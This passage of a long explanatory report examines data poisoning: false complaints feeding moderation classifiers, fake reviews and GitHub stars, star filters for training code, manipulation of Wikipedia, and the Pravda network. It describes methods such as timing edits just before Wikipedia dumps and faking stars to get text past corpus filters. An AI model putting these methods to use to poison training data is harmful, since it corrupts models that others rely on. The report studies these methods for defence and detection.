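- Complaints send the post to a moderator, who is in a hurry and removes it by mistake. Again no model has changed.
- A classifier counts complaints as one of its inputs. False complaints raise the score of that one post, but the classifier will judge other posts as before.
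- The platform trains its next classifier on past complaints. Now the false ones can alter how it treats people whom nobody reported.

Only the last is poisoning, and the damage depends on what the platform uses as the label. If it treats every reported post as abusive, each false complaint adds a wrong label. If it uses the moderator's decision instead, a false complaint about a harmless post usually adds a correctly labeled example, which may even help the classifier. In that case, attackers add a wrong label only when they fool the moderator.

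Bursztein advises operators not to let feedback trigger penalties directly, but to first assess whether it is authentic and then combine it with other signals. This is sensible advice, and it would stop the attack on the 50-complaint rule. He does not discuss the drawback that abusive posts stay up while complaints are being checked. Real complaints can also look like fake ones. A new user who is being harassed has no record of reliable reports, and if ten friends complain on her behalf within an hour, they look rather like a coordinated group.

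Even a good check can discard many genuine complaints. If a platform receives 10,000 genuine complaints and 500 false ones, a check that catches 90 per cent of the false ones and wrongly sets aside 5 per cent of the genuine ones will discard 450 false complaints and 500 genuine ones. This only delays moderation if a moderator eventually reads the discarded complaints, but if nobody does, 500 genuine reports of abuse are ignored. An operator could reasonably use a stricter check for complaints that will become training labels than for those that only put a post in a moderator's queue, because people can still act on a genuine complaint that is left out of the training data.

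### Telling a changed classifier from a misled moderator

When a post disappears after a burst of complaints, the person who wrote it can't tell whether a rule, a moderator or a classifier removed it. The three have different effects on other people's posts, and on the classifier's scores if anyone can obtain them.

| What to check | Misled moderator | Triggered rule | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
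| Similar posts that nobody reported | Mostly stay up | Stay up | Begin to disappear |
| Similar new posts after the complaints stop | Mostly stay up | Stay up | Keep disappearing until the operator fixes the model |
| The classifier's score for an identical text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |

The score is the best of these checks, because unreported posts may also start to disappear when the platform rewrites its policy or lowers the score at which it removes a post, and neither requires a new model. Most platforms keep their scores private, but Perspective gave them out, so researchers could submit the same text years apart.

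Toxicity scores can change without an attack. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, resubmitted about 100,000 text prompts that Perspective had scored before September 2020. The number rated as toxic fell from about 22,000 to about 11,000. The researchers attributed the drop to routine retraining, and nobody has suggested sabotage. They recommend regularly rescoring a control set of texts, which would at least show when a model has changed.

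To connect the change to a campaign, an investigator would need pairs of sentences that differ only in the word the campaign targeted. If the toxicity score for "I will google it tonight" has risen and the score for the same sentence with another search engine's name has not, routine retraining is a less likely explanation. But press coverage could have spread the new insult to people who had never heard of the campaign, and the model might have learned from their comments. Only the operator could find out, by retraining the model without the campaign's examples.

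For Operation Google, the comparison would need scores from before 22 September 2016, but Jigsaw did not open Perspective to outside users until 2017. The service will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers could check whether harmless mentions of Google score unusually high in these, but without the earlier scores they could not tell when that began.

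## Fake reviews, ratings and engagement

Online shops, app stores and code-sharing sites publish dated records of ratings and popularity, the kind of record researchers lacked when they wanted to know whether Operation Google had changed Perspective. Economists and computer scientists have therefore measured the effects of fake reviews and fake "stars" in some detail, but they have mostly studied how people responded rather than whether a trained model changed.

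### From the star rating to the training data

The simplest effect of a bought review is to change the average rating that shoppers see. Suppose a phone charger has 40 reviews averaging 3.8 stars, and the seller buys 20 five-star reviews. The average rises to 4.2. This may mislead shoppers, but the shop's software has only calculated an average.

The rating can also affect search results. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021) states that platforms such as Amazon use product ratings when they rank products. If the ranking formula stays the same, a higher rating moves the charger up the page without changing how the formula treats other products.

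Fake activity becomes data poisoning when a model learns from it. A shop may train its ranking model on past searches and purchases, or a fraud detector on past reviews. People recruited to write reviews often buy the product first, which leaves a record of a sale as well as a review. If the product is a charger, a ranking model trained on these records could learn to rank it higher in searches for chargers. Fake reviews that the shop failed to catch could also enter the fraud detector's training data labeled as genuine. A detector trained on that data might then miss similar fakes for other products.

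Many recommendation systems keep a set of learned numbers for each product, based on who bought it, and update those numbers as new purchases come in. A seller who fakes purchases just to raise one product's ranking therefore also changes part of the model.

### Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private online groups where Amazon sellers offered to compensate people for buying a product and reviewing it favourably. The assistants recorded which products the sellers were promoting and for how long. The researchers then tracked the ratings, reviews, prices, advertising and sales rank of about 1,500 of these products on Amazon. They could see sellers openly asking for fake reviews, whereas most research on the subject has to infer with a detector which reviews are fake.

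*The Market for Fake Reviews* reports that products' average ratings and review counts rose significantly after sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, but only for a short time. Sellers did this for many kinds of product, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The paper concludes that sellers mostly used fake reviews to promote poor products rather than to help good ones get noticed.

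A rise in sales during a promotion doesn't prove that the reviews caused it, because a seller might have cut the price or bought more advertising in the same week. The researchers therefore also used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy, whose timing the sellers had not chosen, and concluded from it that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

The study does not determine whether any Amazon model learned from the fake purchases. Shoppers may have trusted the inflated rating, or the product may have appeared higher in search results, or both.

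A similar study of a language model would be much harder. Ratings and sales ranks change daily, so a researcher can compare hundreds of products before, during and after their promotions. A developer may train a new large model only every few months, usually without saying exactly when it collected the text. An investigator then has only an old model and a new one to compare, and they differ in many ways besides the planted text.

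### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers share code. Users can star a project, called a repository, and many people look at star counts when choosing software. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (Hao He and colleagues, 2024) presents StarScout, a tool that looks for bought stars, and applies it to a public archive containing 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

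StarScout looks for two patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts.** The account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and does nothing else on GitHub. The tool ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected stars, since merchants rarely sell fewer than that.
- **Accounts acting together.** At least 50 accounts star the same group of at least 10 repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. This is hard for a merchant to avoid, because the same accounts have to serve many customers quickly.

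A real person may open an account, star one project and lose interest. Fake accounts also star popular projects that never paid them, probably to look normal. As a final filter, the researchers therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected stars and these made up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10 per cent of all the stars it had ever received.

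The six million in the paper's title counts the suspected stars before this filter, across 26,254 repositories. The filter left 3.81 million stars, about 301,000 accounts and 18,617 repositories. For campaigns, 3.81 million is the better figure to quote.

To find out how much StarScout missed, the researchers tested it on a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed, and it found 81 per cent of the repositories and 76 per cent of the accounts. False alarms were harder to measure because nobody can tell whether a given star was bought, so the researchers checked whether flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub. About 90 per cent had, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57 and 3.5 per cent.

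These checks are encouraging but indirect. GitHub may have removed a repository for containing malware or pirated software rather than for fake stars, and a repository can be malicious without having bought stars. He and colleagues point out that even 99 per cent precision would leave about 180 repositories wrongly accused, and say their evidence alone does not justify taking a repository down.

Fake stars made up at most about 1 per cent of all stars in any month. In July 2024, however, about one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with such campaigns appeared on GitHub's Trending page, which suggests its ranking algorithm screens out most of them. The true number may be higher, since the archive of that page covers only five programming languages.

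He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. Their statistical model follows each repository month by month and accounts for lasting differences between repositories. The table shows the change in new real stars associated with a 1 per cent increase in stars of each kind.

| Time after the increase | 1% more fake stars | 1% more real stars |
|---|---|---|
| One month | +0.07% | +0.36% |
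| Two months | +0.03% | +0.15% |
| Later months | −0.04% | +0.10% |

Bought stars seem to bring a little real attention for up to two months and then become a liability. The researchers warn that this may not be cause and effect, because an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that few people like. The model also counts any bought star that StarScout missed as real, so part of the early gain could be more bought stars.

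### Stars as a filter for training code

The Pile, an open corpus for training language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, took its code from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. This followed the example of OpenAI, which had gathered text for GPT-2 from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, the site's score for votes. Someone who could fake stars or karma could help a text pass these filters.

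A single batch of 100 stars would have been enough to qualify an obscure repository for the Pile if it already had a few of its own. But there is no public evidence that anyone bought stars to get code into training data, and the known campaigns are poorly suited to it. The Pile came out well before fake stars surged in 2024. About 84 per cent of the repositories that He and colleagues identified were active for less than ten days, so anyone building a dataset would have had to copy most of them quickly. The names of the deleted repositories suggest that their owners wanted people to download supposed game cheats, pirated software or cryptocurrency bots, many of which were probably malware.

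Some developers may not want to filter by stars, because it can make a model worse. SantaCoder, a small code model released in 2023, performed worse when it was trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars.

### One-star ratings for CNN and fake plays for songs

The one-star campaign that 4chan users ran against the CNN app in 2017 shows that the number of fake ratings is a poor measure of their effect. Bursztein calls it one of the most egregious attempts that year to weaponise feedback, but doesn't give figures for how far the app's rating or ranking fell.

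The effect of fake one-star ratings on an app's average depends on how many ratings the app already has. In an invented example, 5,000 fake ratings would lower a 4.2 average to 4.05 if the app had 100,000 ratings, and to 1.9 if it had 2,000. The drop would be larger if the store gave recent ratings more weight, and would disappear if the store deleted the fake ones. Anyone judging a real campaign would need the same information about the app and the store.

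Fake plays on music services can earn money directly, because the services pay royalties based on how often a song is played. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with fraud for allegedly using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. They said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he once estimated that his accounts could play songs 661,440 times a day. At half a cent per play, that comes to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

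The scheme prosecutors describe depended on the services counting plays, not on a model learning from them. Smith allegedly spread the plays over many songs so that none would look suspiciously popular. Someone trying to get a song recommended to real listeners would be more likely to concentrate the plays on a few songs. As a side effect, the fake plays might still have affected a recommendation model if the services trained one on their listening records.

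### Enforcement in the US, the UK and the EU

The US Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule bans fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and some ways of suppressing bad reviews. It also bans buying or selling fake followers, likes and views. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of more than $53,000 per violation.

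Enforcement was slow to begin. DLA Piper (2025) reported in December that the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a breach of the rule in one case, against a business called Growth Cave. In April 2026, the FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by their own employees. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend part of it once the company and its owners have paid $750,000. In May, the government sued Premium Home Service, which had allegedly invented local repair firms and, according to the FTC, used fake five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones.

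Two cases from October show the limits of the FTC's rule on fake reviews. Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains that the rule's ban on fake reviews applies only to those who write, create, buy or sell them. The FTC invoked the rule against Digital Forensics, which had allegedly told employees to post reviews and paid other people to write them. It relied on a general ban on deceptive practices against GovAssist instead, because the complaint doesn't identify who produced the fake reviews that the company pointed to.

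The largest settlement is with the clothing retailer Shein, which agreed in November to pay $100 million without admitting liability. The deal also covers late deliveries and claims about cotton and suppliers, so the sum does not measure the harm done by the reviews. The settlement still needs a judge's approval, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews*. According to the complaint, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026), Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy", but put one- to three-star reviews with similar wording through extra screening, which could delay or block them. Training data taken from the published reviews would therefore include too few negative ones, even though no outsider had planted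 anything.

The UK has banned fake reviews and the hiding of negative ones since April 2025, and businesses must also take reasonable steps to keep fake reviews off their sites. Mondaq's *CMA Steps Up Enforcement On Fake And Misleading Reviews* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) checked more than 100 businesses' websites in July 2025 and found that over half might be breaking the law. In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. It can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to A&O Shearman's *CMA Targets Fake Online Reviews In Expanding Consumer Enforcement Programme* (2026). *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA imposed over £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October, but that total covers consumer cases of all kinds.

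EU law has banned posting or commissioning fake reviews since May 2022. A business that claims its reviews come from real customers must also take reasonable steps to check that they do. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

Legal cases are generally better evidence of intent than of effect. Investigators can obtain internal records that outside researchers rarely can, such as those showing that a company's staff wrote its reviews. But investigators seldom need to find out whether the reviews changed a ranking or a model. Many of the claims above are also still allegations or come from cases that settled.

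### Why the known fakes are only part of the total

TruHeight's employees allegedly posted thousands of reviews on the company's own website, where another retailer's fraud detector would not have seen them. Researchers who join private groups can record activity only in the groups they find. StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, and could miss a merchant who delivers stars slowly or uses each account for only a few customers. The StarScout paper cites earlier research on sellers of Facebook likes who escaped similar detectors by imitating ordinary users.

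False alarms push the count the other way. If precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are fake, and recall is the share of all fake accounts that the detector flags, then:

true total = number flagged × precision ÷ recall

StarScout's count of fake accounts is too low if its precision is higher than its recall. Suppose 90 per cent of the 301,000 accounts it flagged are fake. If it found 76 per cent of all fake accounts, which was its recall in the malware test, the total would be about 356,000. If it found only 40 per cent, because other merchants hide better, the total would be about 677,000. He and colleagues could measure recall only on a campaign that someone had already discovered, and the fake accounts in undiscovered campaigns are probably harder to detect.

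## Manipulation of Wikipedia and other reference sources

A false statement in Wikipedia can spread much further than a fake review, which mostly affects the product it describes. Search engines, other websites and developers of language models all copy from Wikipedia. Errors spread the same way from other reference sources, such as the free map data that programmers build into their software.

### Why Wikipedia counts for more than its size

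Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a training corpus, but developers have often given it extra weight. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, gives figures for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the corpus's 499 billion tokens (0.6 per cent) but made up 3 per cent of the text used in training. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so it covered Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of the text from Common Crawl. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore counted about seven times as much as a sentence on an average page from the crawl. Most companies no longer publish such figures, so outsiders don't know how much weight Wikipedia gets today.

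Developers have also used Wikipedia to decide which other pages to keep in their training data. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured web pages that resembled a set of trusted texts, including Wikipedia. Meta's filter for its first LLaMA model, in 2023, favoured pages that resembled the ones Wikipedia articles cite. Planting links to a propaganda site in Wikipedia articles could therefore make a filter like Meta's more likely to favour pages from that site, although a few thousand planted links would make little difference among the millions of genuine ones.

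Chatbots that search the web also often fetch Wikipedia articles and cite them, so a false edit can reach an answer without any training.

### From an edit to a training corpus

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and the change usually appears at once. About twice a month, the Wikimedia Foundation, the US nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, publishes a "dump" containing the current text of every article in each language edition. A developer downloads a dump, strips out the formatting and adds the text to the training corpus. The tools that strip the formatting often remove footnotes too, so a planted link may disappear while the sentence it supports stays.

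Volunteers can revert a bad edit by restoring the previous version of the article, and automated programs revert much of the crude vandalism within minutes. If the trouble continues, an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) can protect the page so that only established accounts can edit it. On English Wikipedia, the mildest common form of protection shuts out accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. These defences work well against swear words on a famous person's page but badly against a plausible sentence on a page that nobody watches.

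How long an edit lasts largely determines whether it reaches a corpus. An edit made at a random moment and reverted half an hour later has about a 1 in 700 chance of appearing in a dump. A false statement that survives for ten years will appear in about 240 consecutive dumps, so it hardly matters which one a developer picks.

An attacker can make a malicious edit more likely to end up in a Wikipedia dump by timing it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that the Wikimedia Foundation makes its dumps on a known schedule and copies the articles in a predictable order. They estimated that someone who edited each article just before it was copied could get text into the dump for about 6.5 per cent of articles before anyone reverted the edits. They calculated this from past edits and did not try the attack. Reverting such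 an edit afterwards would clean the next dump, but not the copies that developers had already downloaded.

### Undisclosed paid editing

The Wikimedia Foundation lets people edit Wikipedia for money if they disclose who is paying them. It introduced this rule after volunteers in 2013 blocked more than 250 accounts connected to Wiki-PR, a firm that sold edits. Many paid editors still don't disclose their clients, because volunteers tend to scrutinize paid edits.

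The Orangemoody case of 2015, named after the first account investigators found, was larger. Its operators searched English Wikipedia for articles about businesses and artists that reviewers had rejected or deleted, often for sounding like advertisements. They then contacted the businesses and artists, sometimes posing as administrators, and demanded money to publish and protect the articles. After a two-month investigation, volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. Blocking so many accounts required a special program, according to *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. In a statement quoted in Splinter's *Wikipedia editors just banned 381 accounts*, the Wikimedia Foundation said the edits were similar enough for the community to believe that one group was behind them.

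The figure of 381 is a minimum. Investigators connected the accounts partly by editing style and partly by technical records, such as internet addresses, which only a few trusted volunteers can see. Wikipedia deletes these records after about three months. According to its *Long-term abuse/Orangemoody* page, the count therefore includes only accounts active between the end of April and early August, many of which had been editing before that. The page attributes the discovery partly to luck. AFP's *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* (2015) reported that the scheme had probably been running "for some time", but nobody could date its start.

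In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British nonprofit newsroom, alleged a more discreet scheme in which the London public-relations firm Portland paid outsiders to edit Wikipedia for clients, including the state of Qatar. According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, which summarises the press coverage, the alleged edits ran from 2016 to 2024, and a business called Web3 Consulting made many of the edits up to 2021. Portland denies having a relationship with that business.

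If the allegations are right, the first of these edits went unexposed for nearly ten years. Insiders helped to reveal them. A former PR employee quoted in TBIJ's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* recalled that "the question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught". Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a digital threats research group at the University of Toronto, told TBIJ that small edits make a story credible because people hardly notice them (Citizen Lab, *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires*, 2026).

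Small edits are also harder to trace into a model. An Orangemoody article was a block of new text, so an investigator could search for it in a corpus. If a paid editor only deletes a paragraph of criticism, there is no new text to search for, and the investigator has to check whether the model is missing something it would otherwise have learned.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators ran the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and slanted its articles towards the views of the country's radical right. They played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The article on the Jasenovac concentration camp, for example, called it a "collection camp" and labour camp. The administrators blocked editors who objected. Their leader, known as Kubura, used about 80 false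 accounts, which made the group's policies look more popular than they were.

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) recounts that editors had been complaining about the distorted articles since about 2007, and the press since 2010. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students to use other sources. But the people with the power to correct the articles were the ones distorting them, and the complaints procedure for Wikipedia as a whole failed to remove those people. Volunteers from across Wikipedia's projects finally banned Kubura in November 2020.

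In June 2021 the Foundation published an assessment by an unnamed outside expert. The expert concluded that the group had taken control of the edition and deliberately distorted its content. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's description of the members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of running separate editions for variants of one language. Because speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can largely understand one another, editors could choose an edition by political outlook, and the Croatian edition lost people who would have argued with the group.

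*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares these editions to explain why the Croatian one was taken over. Serbian Wikipedia also contained nationalist bias, but it had given new editors an open route to positions of power early on, so it had a larger and more varied group of people to resist a takeover. The Croatian group instead promoted its friends. The Community Data Science Collective's summary of its own research, *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, describes the Croatian case as an apparent outlier.

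Routine quality checks would probably have missed the group's takeover of Croatian Wikipedia. In a 2011 study, specialists compared 250 randomly chosen pairs of articles from Croatian Wikipedia and the national encyclopedia. They judged 91 per cent of the Wikipedia articles neutral, compared with 98 per cent of the encyclopedia's. The group had only recently taken control, so later articles may have been worse. But a few people can rewrite the history of a war without touching articles on unrelated subjects such as chemistry or football, and a developer who sampled the edition at random would have seen mostly unrelated articles.

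### Ten years of invented Russian history

A contributor to Chinese Wikipedia known as Zhemao wrote 206 articles of fictional history and added to hundreds more. She started in 2010 with false stories about a Chinese official and began inventing Russian history in 2012. In her best-known invention, the princes of Tver and Moscow fought for generations over a great silver mine at Kashin, a real Russian town. She claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history, and used at least four other accounts that vouched for one another.

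A fantasy novelist called Yifan exposed Zhemao in June 2022 while looking for ideas. According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, he noticed that the Russian articles on the same events were much shorter than the Chinese ones, or did not exist. He also looked up a footnote on medieval mining and found a paper about automated mining in the twenty-first century. Any editor could have done either of these things in the previous decade, but volunteers usually checked that an article had sources and wasn't copied, and trusted that an obscure Russian book supported her claims.

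Zhemao apologised and said she was a housewife with a high-school education. She had begun by inventing details to fill gaps in her understanding of her sources, then invented more to support them. There is no sign that she was thinking of language models, so her articles were bad data rather than poisoning. Editors deleted most of the articles within weeks, but one of the longer ones had already become a "featured article", a mark of quality, and other people had translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. The official notice about the case included a warning that false information might have spread to other platforms.

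### Small languages and machine translation

A Wikipedia edition with few readers can fill up with bad text even if nobody is lying. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia. The editor had worked on them for about seven years, largely by taking English text and swapping in words from an online dictionary. The editor meant to help, and too few Scots speakers were around to notice.

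With machine translation, people can make the same mistake much faster. In 2025, volunteers on four African-language editions estimated to MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. According to the same report, people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly everything on Greenlandic Wikipedia, and its administrator asked for it to be closed.

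A thousand bad articles would be about 0.01 per cent of English Wikipedia but half of an edition with 2,000 articles. For some languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest bodies of text online, so the corpus contains little other text to outweigh it. Developers increase its influence further by repeating text in scarce languages during training. When Google trained a multilingual version of its language model BERT in 2018, sampling text in proportion to its size would have made English come up about 1,000 times as often as Icelandic. Google reduced this to about 100 times, so each Icelandic sentence counted roughly ten times as much relative to an English one.

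This is a sensible way to help a model learn Icelandic, but in a language where most of the articles are faulty translations, it repeats the faults. A translation program trained on those articles may then produce worse text, which somebody pastes into the next article. Only people who read the language can break this cycle, and probably only they would notice a deliberate attack.

### Links to the Pravda network

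Another way to manipulate Wikipedia is to get it to cite a dubious website, which makes the site's claims look better sourced. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, using only a list of the network's domains and Wikipedia's public search interface. Links had been appearing faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so some had been there for about three years.

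| Language edition | Links |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Other editions | 166 |

Nearly 80 per cent of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Russian Wikipedia has about 2 million articles, so even there fewer than 1 in 2,000 had such a link. The Bashkir and Tatar editions, written in minority languages of Russia, had about as many links as the French edition, though they are far smaller. DFRLab took this as a sign that someone was targeting Russia's domestic audience. It is equally likely that editors translated articles from Russian and kept the footnotes.

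The count shows that the links existed, but not who added them or why. DFRLab writes of "laundering" and strategic use, and suggests that similar biographies in several languages point to coordination. But editors often translate biographies, and a war leads to new articles and footnotes even without a campaign. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, which an editor in a hurry could mistake for a local news site. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the articles recorded Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion", which a Kremlin operative would be unlikely to use. To find out whether there was a campaign, someone would have to check the edit histories for whether a few accounts, or accounts with little other activity, had added most of the links. The published analysis covers languages, domains and topics, but not editors.

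DFRLab also questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. None warned users about the network or refused to direct them to it, and some answers displayed its content. The researchers called this a simple test and did not trace any answer to a Wikipedia article. A chatbot with a search engine can find a Pravda page without any link from Wikipedia. The Atlantic Council's summary of the investigation described exposure to pro-Kremlin messages through chatbots as a "direct consequence" of the network's presence on Wikipedia and in news outlets that chatbots cite, but the investigation contains no evidence for that. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network*, which follows the network's links across the wider web, mentions another study by the same institute that found popular models rarely cited the network.

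### Natural Earth and the map of Crimea

Natural Earth is a free map dataset that many programmers use to draw countries. Its standard version shows Crimea as part of Russia, which annexed the peninsula in 2014. Most governments regard Crimea as Ukrainian, so a reader who sees it shown as Russian in a chart, or hears the same from a chatbot, might suspect that somebody tampered with the data.

The maintainers, though, follow a public but contested mapping convention. They draw borders according to who controls the ground rather than who has the legal right to it. They apply this rule in places where Russia has no stake, showing Northern Cyprus and Somaliland separately although few governments recognise either. They also offer alternative files that draw the borders as particular countries, including Ukraine, see them. An attacker would have little reason to announce the distortion and supply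 a corrected version beside it.

The label can still mislead people. A programmer who downloads the standard file may never read the rule, and the finished map shows only "Russia". A model trained on text and code based on the file could learn the same label without the explanation. This would look more like an attack if the maintainers had broken their own rule for Crimea alone, or if an outsider had changed the label without their agreement.

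### Requests from US officials

In April 2025, Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, accused the Wikimedia Foundation of letting foreign actors manipulate information on Wikipedia. The Foundation responded by pointing to Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and reliable sources. In August, James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, asked the Foundation for records on organised attempts to slant articles, citing reports of anti-Israel and pro-Kremlin editing. They also requested identifying details, including IP addresses, for editors disciplined by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a volunteer panel that settles the most serious disputes. The Foundation said it welcomed the chance to answer the questions and discuss how it protects the integrity of its information.

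Such records could help show who was behind an edit and why, but they may be less useful for older cases because the kind of technical data that exposed Orangemoody is kept for only a few months. Handing over names may also drive volunteers who fear exposure away from the disputed articles that most need them. Smallbones presumed that the author of the Croatian assessment stayed anonymous to avoid harassment.

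### Whether a model's answers changed

No public evidence links any of these manipulations to a changed answer from a trained language model. The best-documented effect on an automated answer is from May 2018, when Google's search results listed "Nazism" as an ideology of the California Republican Party. Google blamed vandalism on Wikipedia, from which it had taken the information. This case was simpler because Google had copied the text into a panel beside the results, so no model had to learn it.

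Text from two of these cases almost certainly entered a training corpus. Google said it trained its 2018 multilingual BERT on full dumps of about 100 of the largest Wikipedias, including the Croatian and Chinese editions. At that time, the Croatian group controlled its edition and Zhemao had been writing about Russia for six years. Developers who later used either edition before its clean-up would have taken in the same articles. The Orangemoody articles, by contrast, had been gone since 2015.

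Multilingual BERT was built to analyse text rather than write it, so an investigator cannot ask it about Jasenovac. A newer chatbot that plays down the camp would not prove much either, since it could have learned to do so from Croatian newspapers, books or forums. Zhemao's inventions would make a much better test. The Kashin silver mine never existed, so if a model describes it with search switched off, it either learned about the mine from her articles, their copies or later reports of the hoax, or made up a description from the name in the question. An investigator would therefore have to ask about minor characters and battles that appeared in the deleted articles but not in the news coverage, and include some newly invented ones to see how often the model makes up an answer.

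## The Pravda network: what it publishes and whether it is aimed at machines

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin news and commentary, translate it by machine and publish it in dozens of languages. It is the most commonly given example of an attempt to poison language models. DFRLab found its sites cited on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. *Pravda* means "truth" in Russian, and according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), the sites have no connection with the Russian news outlets called Pravda. Researchers have measured the network's output in detail but know much less about its purpose.

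### From local news portals to 47 languages

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 websites in three groups. The oldest group, which began in 2013, had 147 sites that mostly carried harmless local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers, mainly in Ukrainian towns. The five sites that gave the Pravda network its name started publishing in June 2023 for readers in France, Spain, Poland, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the US.

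The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which coordinates fact-checkers, found that the network had expanded significantly within weeks of being exposed (*Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, 2024). At the end of May, days before the European Parliament election, someone registered more web addresses in Russia, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda tries a new route*.

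By early 2025 the network had 97 sites, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). They used 182 web addresses, many of which only redirected visitors to another address. The new sites covered much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and some were devoted to NATO or to a single politician, such as Emmanuel Macron. A site for Syria appeared shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

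The published counts cover different sites and periods:

| Who counted | Sites | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM, summer 2023 | 5 | 152,464 in under three months |
| American Sunlight Project, early 2025 | 97 | Over 3.6 million a year (estimate) |
| DFRLab, April 2025 | Not given | Over 3.7 million in total |
| ISD | 87 | Over 5.8 million since 2014 |
| CheckFirst, latest count | 88 | Over 15 million in 47 languages |

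DFRLab published its total in *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, which introduced a public dashboard built with CheckFirst. CheckFirst had earlier counted 7 million articles. It announced the rise to 15 million together with a new version of its dataset, so some of the extra articles may be old ones it had not collected before.

In 2026 Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed the German edition. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz reports that she counted more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 the average was 100 a day. Either the German edition has slowed to about a seventh of that rate or the two figures measure different things.

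### How the sites work

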